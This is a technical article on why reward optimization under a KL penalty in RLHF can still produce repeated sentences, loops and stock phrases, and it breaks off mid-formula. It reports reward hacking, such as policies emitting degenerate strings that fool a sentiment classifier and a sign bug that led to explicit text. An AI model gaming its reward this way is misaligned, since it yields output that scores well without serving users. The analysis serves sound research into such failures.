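# Repetitive and templated text from reward optimization under a KL penalty

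## Reward optimization, the KL penalty and the text it was meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people rate highly. Developers build an automatic score that stands in for people's ratings, then adjust the model so that its text scores higher. Such scores have flaws, and training tends to favor text that exploits them. Most developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is fairly good at keeping text fluent, but it may do little to prevent repeated sentences and stock phrases, because language models tend to give these a high probability, as they do fluent text. A model in training could then fill its answers with them, with little increase in the penalty, whenever the score rewards such text or doesn't mark it down.

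### Tokens, policies and reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019, has 50,257 of them). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

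ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₖ ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁)

Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

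A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers often train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The model that reinforcement learning then changes is called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, the policy gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x).

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the recipe that concerns us here. They showed people four continuations of a passage and asked which was best. From the answers they fitted a reward model, r, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The fitting treats the chance that people pick response b out of the four as

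e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

and adjusts r until the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. In the reinforcement learning step the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes well-scoring responses more probable and badly scoring ones less so.

Nobody needs to read the responses used in this step. For one of their tasks, continuing a story in a happy tone, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, while the policy trained on two million scored responses. The policy therefore has many chances to produce text that the reward model scores wrongly. Reward hacking is gaining reward through a flaw in the score without doing what the designers wanted. Over-optimization is the related failure in which training continues past the point where a higher score still means better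 output. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists repeated text among the visible signs of over-optimization, along with sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

### What the objective charges for

Ziegler and colleagues did not train the policy on r alone. They trained it on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the reference model, which stays frozen during training. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The logarithm compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same response. If a response is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is β × ln 20, or about 3β. If a response is less likely under the policy, the penalty is negative and adds slightly to the reward. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler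 divergence KL(π‖ρ), which is never negative and is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence.

The logarithm splits into two parts that do different jobs:

log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = (surprisal of y under ρ) − (surprisal of y under π)

The penalty on a response increases with its surprisal under the reference model and decreases with its surprisal under the policy, so the policy is penalized less when its output is less predictable. Since surprisal is never negative, the log ratio for a response can't exceed its surprisal under the reference model. Lambert explains that because the penalty is averaged over text the policy generates, it is large where the policy assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model, while text the policy has stopped generating contributes almost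 nothing.

The KL-penalized objective is older than RLHF. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control from the 2000s, and Ziegler and colleagues took theirs from earlier experiments by Jaques and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues found that a fixed β gives only loose control over the divergence, since runs that differed only in random seed sometimes ended at quite different values. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β. It raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones, with each continuation about 24 tokens long. A total of this kind, the number of nats a policy may diverge from its reference over one response or episode, is called a KL budget.

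### Training without the penalty

To test the effect of the KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without it. The prompts were passages from books, and the reward came from a classifier they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. In all the samples they print, the policy continued with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", set between exclamation marks, even though one passage was about a quarrel over a dress and another was about an aircraft that had exploded. The policy's output received a mean reward of about +8 in log odds, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive according to the classifier.

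A simpler remedy, an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish. Most samples now contained "Love this ride instantly", mixed with the names Liam and Chloe, and the mean score was about the same. The KL penalty also rewards entropy, but it has a second part that penalizes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Since the entropy bonus lacks that second part, this result is decent evidence that the second part keeps the output in English.

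Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the full KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, which matters because people had compared samples from the reference model and had never seen anything like "These These These". In the storytelling tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and for staying on topic. Later accounts add that it prevents "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities the model had before. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists this alongside preventing language drift and over-optimization.

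No part of this objective directly measures whether text is informative or readable. The reward measures whatever the comparisons or the classifier measured. The KL term measures likelihood relative to another model, and likely text is usually readable because of the data that model was trained on. A coding mistake at OpenAI led a policy to produce text that Ziegler and colleagues describe as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in natural language, whatever the prompt.

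Milder effects appear even when training works as planned. When the model was trained with the KL penalty and a reward based on human comparisons, labelers preferred its happy continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases. The paper prints nine of these continuations, three for each of three randomly drawn passages, and in seven of them somebody smiles or has a great smile. None of the nine continuations from the original model contains a smile. Nine samples prove little, and the labelers had asked for happy text. Still, one would expect this kind of repetition despite a KL penalty, because a smile is a stock gesture that is likely in any novel and that the reward favors almost regardless of the story.

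### Kinds of repetitive text

People use "repetitive" for several different faults, and a measure that catches one can miss the next.

- *Repetition* means the same words, phrases or sentences recurring within one response, as in "The room was clean. The staff were friendly and the room was clean." Researchers often count it in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens.
- A *loop* is repetition that goes on until the length limit cuts the response off. A solution to an equation might reach "Let me check this again" and then consist of that sentence for several thousand tokens.
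- A *template* is a fixed frame or stock phrase that recurs across responses to different prompts, such as "Great question! Here are some things to consider" at the head of answers about tax and about grief. Each answer contains it once, so a count of repeated n-grams inside single responses will not find it. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 had something of this sort in mind when they added human-written answers to their training. In their technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), they observe that optimizing on purely model-generated text drifts toward patterns that are often verbose and formulaic.
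- *Copying from the prompt* reuses the user's own text, as when a summary consists of the article's opening sentence. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers copied heavily and repeated themselves very little.
- *Padding* adds length without adding information: "There are many factors here, and each of them matters in its own way." Every word of it may be new.

Text can be both repetitive and templated. The "These These These" string repeats words within the response, and it is also a template because it appeared in response to unrelated passages.

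Whether repetition is a defect depends on the task. Songs have refrains, and a lease may open twenty clauses with "The Tenant shall" because a change of wording suggests a change of meaning. A count of repeated n-grams will flag the lease as well as a hotel review that repeats itself needlessly. Neither this count nor the KL term measures whether repetition suits the task.

### The argument and the questions it raises

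The case for expecting repetitive text in spite of a KL penalty rests on three premises:

1. The reference model finds repeated and stock text likely.
2. Text that the reference model finds likely is cheap under the penalty.
3. The reward pays for such text, or fails to punish it.

If all three premises hold, a policy can write more of this text without losing reward, and may gain some, while the penalty does little to stop it. The premise that this text incurs little penalty nearly follows from the formula, given the bound on the log ratio above. The other two are empirical and can fail in a particular case. A reference model may assign a sentence high probability once it has already occurred five times but low probability the first time. A reward model may give boilerplate a low score. Even when all three premises hold, it follows only that the penalty fails to block this text. Whether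 training leads the policy to write it depends on what else raises the reward.

To explain a reported case of repetitive output, we need to know how strong the KL penalty was, how likely the text was under the reference model, and what the reward favored. The answers separate cases that look identical. The penalty may have been working as intended but small for this text, because the text was already likely under the reference model. The text may have incurred a large penalty, in which case the reward must have been large enough to outweigh it, or something in the training went wrong. Or the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect on any text.

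The "These These These" samples belong with the last of these cases. They came from training with the KL penalty turned off and a reward that favored cheerful-sounding words in any order. A model of ordinary prose would surely give that opening a tiny probability, so a working penalty would have penalized it heavily. This best-known example of degenerate text from reward optimization is therefore evidence for adding a KL penalty, but it has no bearing on whether repetition that incurs little penalty can persist under one.

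### How strong the penalty is in practice

The measured divergence in nats is a better guide to the penalty's strength than the reported β. β sets how much reward is deducted per nat of divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text, but other setups differ. The penalty's effect also depends on how it is implemented. Shah and colleagues compared ways of estimating the KL from sampled tokens and of using it in training, either as a deduction from the reward or as a separate term in the loss. The simplest estimator is the log ratio itself. When it is used as a loss term, its gradient averages to zero, so it exerts no systematic pull toward the reference model at any β.

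The KL penalty remains standard for training on human preferences, and Lambert describes it as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. But many developers set β near zero or drop the term when training on checkable answers, where a program verifies a mathematical result or runs the code and no learned reward model is used. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for such training and treats β = 1 as a stress test. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 0.001 on reasoning puzzles. The GLM-5 team removed the term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set β to zero for agents that work through the command line. Lambert, a member of the *Tmax* team, adds in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that a small penalty had made training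 collapses milder but had also lowered the reward.

The main reason for dropping the penalty is that a checker is much harder to fool than a reward model, so the penalty has less to protect against but still slows the policy's move away from its original behavior. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports larger gains on a mathematics benchmark without the penalty, though the penalty had helped the model stay factual and well calibrated. Other researchers still find a small penalty useful. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, starting β at 0.005 and reducing it to zero gave about 2% better accuracy than using no penalty at all. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 training steps and accuracy stalled. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found a similar drop in entropy when the penalty was removed for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Falling entropy means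 that the policy's responses to a given prompt are becoming more alike.

When β is zero, the objective does not include the reference model, so a low KL penalty cannot explain anything the policy writes. The starting model's habits still matter because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and early in training these are mostly responses that are likely under the starting model. Lambert calls this an implicit regularization that operates without a penalty. If the starting model often produces a stock phrase, that phrase will appear in many rewarded answers, and training can strengthen it whether or not it helped earn the reward.

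## Why language models give repeated and stock text high probability

The argument's first premise is that a reference model gives repeated and stock text high probability. This is true of repeated sentences, but only after the first repeat, which is usually improbable. Stock phrases are likely for different reasons, and there is less evidence about them.

Researchers first encountered repetition as a problem of decoding, the step in which a program picks tokens using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest total probability. Both methods favor likely text, and in 2020 Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to how generic and repetitive that text often is. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, in which a model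 trained on Wikipedia articles had to continue a passage about a lunar crater. The greedy continuation gave the crater's age in one sentence and then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

### How repetition raises its own probability

A loop like this could be a quirk of greedy decoding, or it could reflect the probabilities themselves. To find out, Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities on repeated text that they had put together by hand. Their model had 750 million parameters and had learned from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For a sentence of L tokens, the average in copy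 n is

TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ p(xₙ,ₗ | all the tokens before it)

where copy 0 is the first occurrence. They also counted the share of tokens that were likelier than in copy 0, and the share that were both likelier than before and the model's top choice. Greedy decoding would pick the tokens in that last group.

A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. All three measures kept rising as copies accumulated, then leveled off. This is called the self-reinforcement effect, and it makes the size of a KL penalty depend a good deal on the number of earlier copies.

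With repetition, the probability of initially likely sentences rose faster and levelled off higher, while random strings showed a weaker effect. The same pattern appeared when the Wikipedia sentences were split into five groups by initial probability, so it isn't just a difference between real sentences and nonsense. This also helps explain why greedy decoding starts repeating itself so easily, because it produces likely sentences, and repetition raises their probability most.

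*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repeating text raises its probability in eleven widely used base models: seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and four of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion. All of them showed a strong effect after ten copies. In the smallest LLaMA, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as the number of copies of "Answer is A" increased.

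In their experiment, unlike the one in 2022, random strings also ended up with probabilities near one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and of their training data may explain the difference (they put the earlier model at 150 million parameters, although its makers report 750 million). If they are right, a low initial probability does less to prevent repetition in a modern model than the 2022 experiment implied.

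They also varied how much of the sentence stayed the same. When only two tokens were fixed and the rest were random, the probability of the second fixed token following the first still rose within several repetitions, from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them, regardless of how many. So repeating a phrase makes it more likely even when the words around it change. In an answer that lists ten holiday destinations, "is known for its" should become more likely with each item.

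The effect also occurs in speech models. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, inserted the word "purple" into the recent output of two models that listen and speak at the same time, then counted how often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often the models said it. When the models responded to recorded conversations for up to an hour, one fell into repetition in 65% of runs and the other in 90%. In the second model, the word that came to dominate a run was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

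Repeating a word makes another copy likely directly after the existing ones, but it doesn't keep raising the word's probability in the text that follows. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in both places. Directly after the copies, the probability climbed and leveled off. One clause later, inside a new sentence, it rose at first and then fell, and a word-by-word comparison showed this drop in all 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability at the later position peaked at 0.22 after three copies and was down to 0.07 after thirty.

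### Copying as a learned shortcut

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy as a shortcut. When the last few words match an earlier passage, the word that followed them there is a good guess for the next word. They did not test this directly, and they write that their analysis does not address the deeper reasons.

Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to occur again. For example, the word "Honolulu" recurs throughout an article on Honolulu. They then trained small models to predict the last quarter of each passage from the first three quarters. They trained one with the earlier words that would come up again hidden, and another with an equal number of randomly chosen words hidden. The first model ended with a higher training loss, so noticing repeated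 words helps a model predict text. When they stopped each token in LLaMA-65B from using information from the token directly before it, reinforcement fell to about a tenth of its strength.

The first two findings explain why training would favor copying words. They don't by themselves explain why a model copies whole sentences, because human authors rarely repeat them. To copy sentences, the model must have learned a rule general enough to apply even where it doesn't help. The results with random strings suggest that it has, since those strings almost certainly never occurred in training.

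The third finding fits a known mechanism. Attention heads in a language model carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head in which a repeated token attends to the token that followed it last time, which makes that continuation more likely. This requires the model to store, at "oranges", a record that "love" came just before it. Blocking attention to the previous token would disrupt that record. Researchers find induction heads with a simple test. In the version used in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the model reads a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice, and a head scores highly if each token in the second copy attends strongly to the token that followed its first occurrence.

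If induction heads cause loops, switching them off should stop the loops. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested this on 100 repetitive texts from LLaMA-3.1-8B, disabling heads at the point where the repetition began. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads (31 out of 1,024) cut repetition sharply. But disabling random heads also helped somewhat, and disabling a larger share of induction heads brought some of the repetition back. I think this is moderate evidence that induction heads contribute to loops, but they can't be the whole cause. They are evidently useful for other things too, since disabling even three of them made the model much worse at recognizing simple patterns such as "XHXH" from examples in its prompt.

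Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give a reason why the results are so mixed. They compared loops that arose spontaneously after ordinary sentences with loops that they induced by showing the model the same passage twice. The model's internal activity differed between the two conditions even though the repeated text was identical. Two attention heads contributed in both, but in the spontaneous loops they became fully active only after about two cycles, and most of the other heads also made small contributions. A more diffuse mechanism may start these loops, with the copying heads contributing once there is repeated text to copy. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) describes a similar buildup in some individual neurons, whose activity keeps increasing as repetition continues.

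Feedback from a model's own output can also produce repetition in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps. Some of these models feed each draft back in as input to the next step. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies this feedback as a cause of repetition, and a model trained without it produced almost none.

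### Rare to enter, hard to leave

Language models give repeated sentences high probability even though they learn to match human text, in which people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues put the rate of such repeats in Wikitext-103 at 0.02%.

The 0.02% is an average over all sentences, nearly all of which follow text without any repetition. Inside a loop, the relevant rate is the one for passages that have already repeated themselves. In a hypothetical corpus of equally long documents, one document in 10,000 consists of a single sentence copied over and over, and in all the others, a sentence repeats the one before it one time in 10,000. Consecutive repeats make up 0.02% of this corpus too. A perfect predictor would give the first repeat a probability of 0.02%. After one repeat, the document is equally likely to be a copied one or an ordinary one with a chance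 repeat, so the probability of another repeat is about 50%. After two repeats, it is 99.99%.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) produced this effect experimentally in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained small models on walks through a network of nodes, in which each walk tries to reach a goal and sometimes goes back to the start. In one version, 0.1% of the training examples were walks that moved back and forth forever between the start and the node next to it. These were too few to noticeably change the model's choices early in a walk. But as a walk kept going back to the start, the probability of going back again climbed toward 1. Without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. Real training data may well contain a few texts that have the same effect, and together with models' general tendency to copy, they are a fairly good answer to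 the objection.

How often a model repeats itself depends on how its text is decoded. When Xu and colleagues decoded greedily, 44.2% of the four-word runs in a continuation were duplicates. When they sampled from the same model, excluding only the least likely tokens, the figure was about 1.5%, close to the 1.1% in human text. Greedy decoding continues a repetition whenever the repeated token is the most likely one, even if its probability is only 0.4. Sampling usually breaks the repetition unless each repeated token has a very high probability. A 20-token sentence is repeated unchanged 12% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 82% of the time if each has a probability of 0.99.

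Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia base models the openings of 16,000 human sentences, and greedy decoding produced repetition in 82% of cases. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, decoded with some randomness and found far fewer loops. Their three base models looped in 0 to 3% of cases on two ordinary benchmarks. On LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, the rate was 16 to 22%, but almost all of these loops were of digits in long calculations. Loops of whole sentences made up about 2% or less. Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the usual reference model in RLHF, had similar rates.

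Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are much more prone to sentence loops. Duan and colleagues measured rates of up to 45% on LoopBench. The models tended to repeat the same reasoning in varied wording before the text began to repeat word for word. Pipis and colleagues trace much of the problem to imperfect learning. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate looped in 4%. If the small model had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, the two rates would be about the same.

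They offer a simple account of how such errors lead into a loop. Suppose that at some point in the training data a fraction p of the texts take an easy step, such as restating a known fact. The rest take the correct next step, which could be any of n different steps depending on the problem. A learner that can't tell which step is correct maximizes the likelihood of its training data by giving

- probability p to the easy step, and
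- probability (1 − p)/n to each of the n hard ones.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the model gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and the correct step only 0.14, even though 70% of the training texts took the correct step. Greedy decoding therefore always takes the easy step. In the network task, where the easy step was going back to the start, a model trained under these conditions reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, below the 20% expected from guessing. The loops disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made the correct branch easier to learn.

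### Why a generic reply can be the likeliest one

A stock phrase can be likely even if it hasn't appeared earlier in the text, because more specific replies divide their probability among many wordings. Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test. If 5% of human replies are just "I'm sorry to hear that" and the other 95% are spread evenly over 1,000 specific wordings, each specific reply has a probability of about 0.1%. The generic reply is about fifty times as likely as any one of them, although a random draw still gives a specific reply 95% of the time.

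That is true of a perfect model of human replies, and an imperfect one will often give the generic reply even more probability. When details of the conversation make one specific reply clearly the best, a model that misses those details spreads its probability over many candidates, while the generic reply keeps its share because it fits nearly every conversation. Pipis and colleagues prove their result for steps in a task, and extending it to conversation is an analogy, though I think a fair one. Short stock replies also have an advantage over long specific ones because each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one.

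Inside a longer text, a stock phrase is a little like a loop because its later words are easy to predict once it has started. Its first word may be no more likely than any other, but after "at the end of the", the word "day" is very likely. This is a reason to distinguish the probability of starting a phrase from the probability of finishing it.

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech with no fixed wording, as in "a warm and thoughtful story about" and "a dark and gripping novel about". In 2024 Shaib and colleagues traced such templates in model output to pretraining data. If the templates come from that data, a base model already favors them before any reward is applied. This is weaker evidence than the measurements on repeated sentences, because finding a template in the training data shows where the model could have learned it, but not how much probability the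 model gives it in a particular answer.

### Where likelihood departs from human judgment

Likelihood works as a measure of fluency, as people often treat it, over only part of its range. Sentences from books and Wikipedia start out with much higher probabilities than strings of random tokens. But at the top of the range, human ratings fall as likelihood rises, which Zhang and colleagues called the "likelihood trap" in 2020.

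Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) report figures in *Penalty Decoding* that support the same conclusion. They generated text from GPT2-XL with several decoding methods and scored it with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely text resembles human writing. The methods included top-k sampling, which draws from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

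| Decoding method | Tokens that were the model's top choice | MAUVE (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 27.0 |
| Beam search | 92% | 17.2 |
| Top-k sampling | 60% | 92.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | 54% | 94.5 |

The text that most resembled human writing used the model's most likely token only about half the time. The same study reports a coherence score based on the likelihood that another language model gives the text. Beam search had the best coherence score, −0.68 against −2.13 for nucleus sampling, but the worst MAUVE score. Scoring text with a second model evidently doesn't correct the first model's tendency to give this kind of text high probability.

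Human judgments tend to agree with MAUVE's automatic scores. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare their original model with a version retrained to avoid repeating sentences. The workers chose the retrained version in 84% of comparisons when both models used greedy decoding, which produces loops, and in 65% when both used nucleus sampling.

The retrained model was also slightly better at predicting human text. This means a good model of human writing doesn't have to favor loops, and the most likely text under a model can be a poor sample of what the model has learned. Text that tells the reader something new has to contain words that are hard to predict, which lower its likelihood, whereas a repeated sentence has no such words. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, repeating a string of random tokens enough times raised its probability from near zero to near 1 without making it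 any more readable.

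## What repetition and templates cost under a KL penalty

The second premise is that text incurs little penalty if the reference model assigns it high probability. For a single response, the bound on the log ratio is almost enough to show this. But the objective averages the log ratio over the policy's responses, so the penalty for a habit also depends on how much those responses vary. A policy with varied responses that each repeat one sentence ten times can incur a far smaller penalty than a policy that always gives the same ordinary answer.

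### The policy with the highest penalized reward

For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The policy that maximizes it takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z, and put this into the objective. What remains is

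J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the divergence from π*, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

Dividing the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ρ(a|x) / ρ(b|x)] × e^((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

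With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by e², or about 7.4, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, where the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They consider this undesirable even if the reward is perfect, and they credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

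A posterior also keeps the faults of its prior where the evidence is uninformative. Suppose the reference model assigns a 90% probability to a third copy of a sentence after the first two. If the reward is the same with or without the third copy, π* also assigns it 90%.

A trained policy only approximates π*, because training stops at some point and the network may be unable to represent π* exactly. The KL penalties calculated below are the lowest possible, and a real policy may incur a larger penalty for the same repetition or template.

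### The price of making something certain

Averaging the two parts of the log ratio over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖ρ) = (average surprisal of π's responses under ρ) − (entropy of π)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a lemma. The policy's entropy is the average surprisal of its responses under the policy itself, and it is zero when the responses are always the same.

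Suppose that the reference model's answers to a prompt are 200 tokens long, with a surprisal of 2 nats per token, or 400 nats per answer. A policy that samples answers exactly as the reference model does also has an entropy of 400 nats, so its KL divergence from the reference model is zero. A policy that always repeats one of these answers word for word has zero entropy, so its KL divergence is 400 nats, even though the answer itself is not unusual.

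What matters for a habit, then, is how often the reference model already has it. Let E be the set of responses to x with some property, such as ending in "I hope this helps!", and let ρ(E) be the probability that the reference model's response has it. One way to make the property certain is to sample from the reference model until a response has it. This gives every response in E the probability ρ_E(y) = ρ(y)/ρ(E), and all others zero. For any policy π whose responses always have the property,

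KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / (ρ(E) ρ_E(y))] = KL(π‖ρ_E) − ln ρ(E)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when π equals ρ_E. So the cheapest way to make E certain is the resampling policy, and it costs

−ln ρ(E)

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that resampling until a response succeeds gives the distribution closest in KL to the original among all distributions whose responses always succeed.

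Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats for happy continuations. That is enough for a trained model to always do something that the reference model does at least once in about 22,000 responses.

Doing something only some of the time is much cheaper. If the reference model does it with probability p, doing it with probability α costs at least

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

If a property appears in one of every 22,000 responses from the reference model, training a policy to show it in every response adds 10 nats of KL divergence, while training it to show the property in a tenth of its responses adds less than 0.7 nats.

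The same quantity determines how much extra reward makes a habit common. If responses in E receive an extra reward b and all else is equal, the odds of E under π* are e^(b/β) times its odds under ρ. If E is rare under ρ, it makes up half of all responses under π* when b is about −β ln ρ(E).

Some properties are hard to learn even though they require little KL divergence. A model may solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so always solving it would require a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, but the model still has to learn which attempts succeed. Copying the previous sentence or adding a fixed closing is easier to learn because it takes hardly any knowledge of the prompt.

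### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes a sentence of 20 tokens, drawing it from the reference model's own distribution, so the sentence costs nothing. It then repeats the sentence nine times without fail. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in the second copy, 0.9 in the third and 0.99 in the other seven, a rise like the one that researchers have measured in real models. The costs are:

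- second copy: 20 × (−ln 0.5) = 13.9 nats
- third copy: 20 × (−ln 0.9) = 2.1 nats
- fourth to tenth copies: 140 × (−ln 0.99) = 1.4 nats

The total is 17.4 nats, so the reference model would write such a response about once in 35 million times. With β = 0.05, the policy loses 0.87 units of reward. That value of β is realistic, since the open-source training code open-instruct uses it, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, by Lambert.

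The table compares this with other patterns that could appear in all of a policy's responses to a prompt. Ordinary text is again at 2 nats per token.

| Habit | Cost in nats | Cost in reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as the reference model does | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a stock closing that the reference model adds one time in ten | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Writing a fresh sentence, then nine copies of it | 17.4 | 0.87 |
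| Writing the same sentence every time, then nine copies of it | 57.4 | 2.87 |
| Giving one particular 200-token answer | 400 | 20 |

The last three habits all produce about 200 tokens. The loops incur little KL penalty because the reference model has almost no uncertainty after the first few copies, so the policy loses little entropy by being predictable there. In an ordinary answer, the reference model has uncertainty throughout, so a policy that fixes every word accumulates a penalty across the whole answer.

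Most of the loop's KL penalty depends on the probability of the second copy's tokens. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the total would be 35.7 nats, and at 0.8 it would be 8.0 nats. The estimate of 13.9 nats for the second copy is probably not too low, because a repeat at a given point would add 8.5 nats if the model matched the 0.02% rate of repeated sentences in Wikipedia articles.

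The KL divergence also depends on which sentences the policy repeats. Suppose that one sentence in ten is easier to repeat, with a probability of 0.8 per token in the second copy. Writing only such sentences adds 2.3 nats, and the loop then adds 8.0, so the total falls from 17.4 nats to 10.3. The KL penalty therefore favors sentences that are easy to repeat.

### Why averages per token hide the cost

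In the example, 80% of the KL penalty comes from the 20 tokens of the second copy, and 8% comes from the last 140 tokens. A policy therefore incurs most of the penalty when it starts a loop and very little for continuing it.

Averaging over tokens hides this. The loop's KL is 17.4 nats over 200 tokens, or 0.087 nats per token, which could also come from slight changes of wording throughout an answer. If the loop went on for fifty copies, the total would rise to 25.4 nats but the average would fall to 0.025, so a developer who watched only the average would see an improvement.

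The choice between summing and averaging the per-token log ratios also matters in the objective itself. Shah and colleagues treat the divergence over the whole response as the intended quantity and estimate it by summing the log ratios over its tokens. Averaging them would deduct about 0.004 from the reward for the ten-copy loop, instead of 0.87.

Another complication is the estimator. Many implementations replace the plain log ratio with an estimator known as K3, which has a lower variance. For a token to which the reference model gives q times the probability that the policy gives it, K3 equals

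q − 1 − ln q

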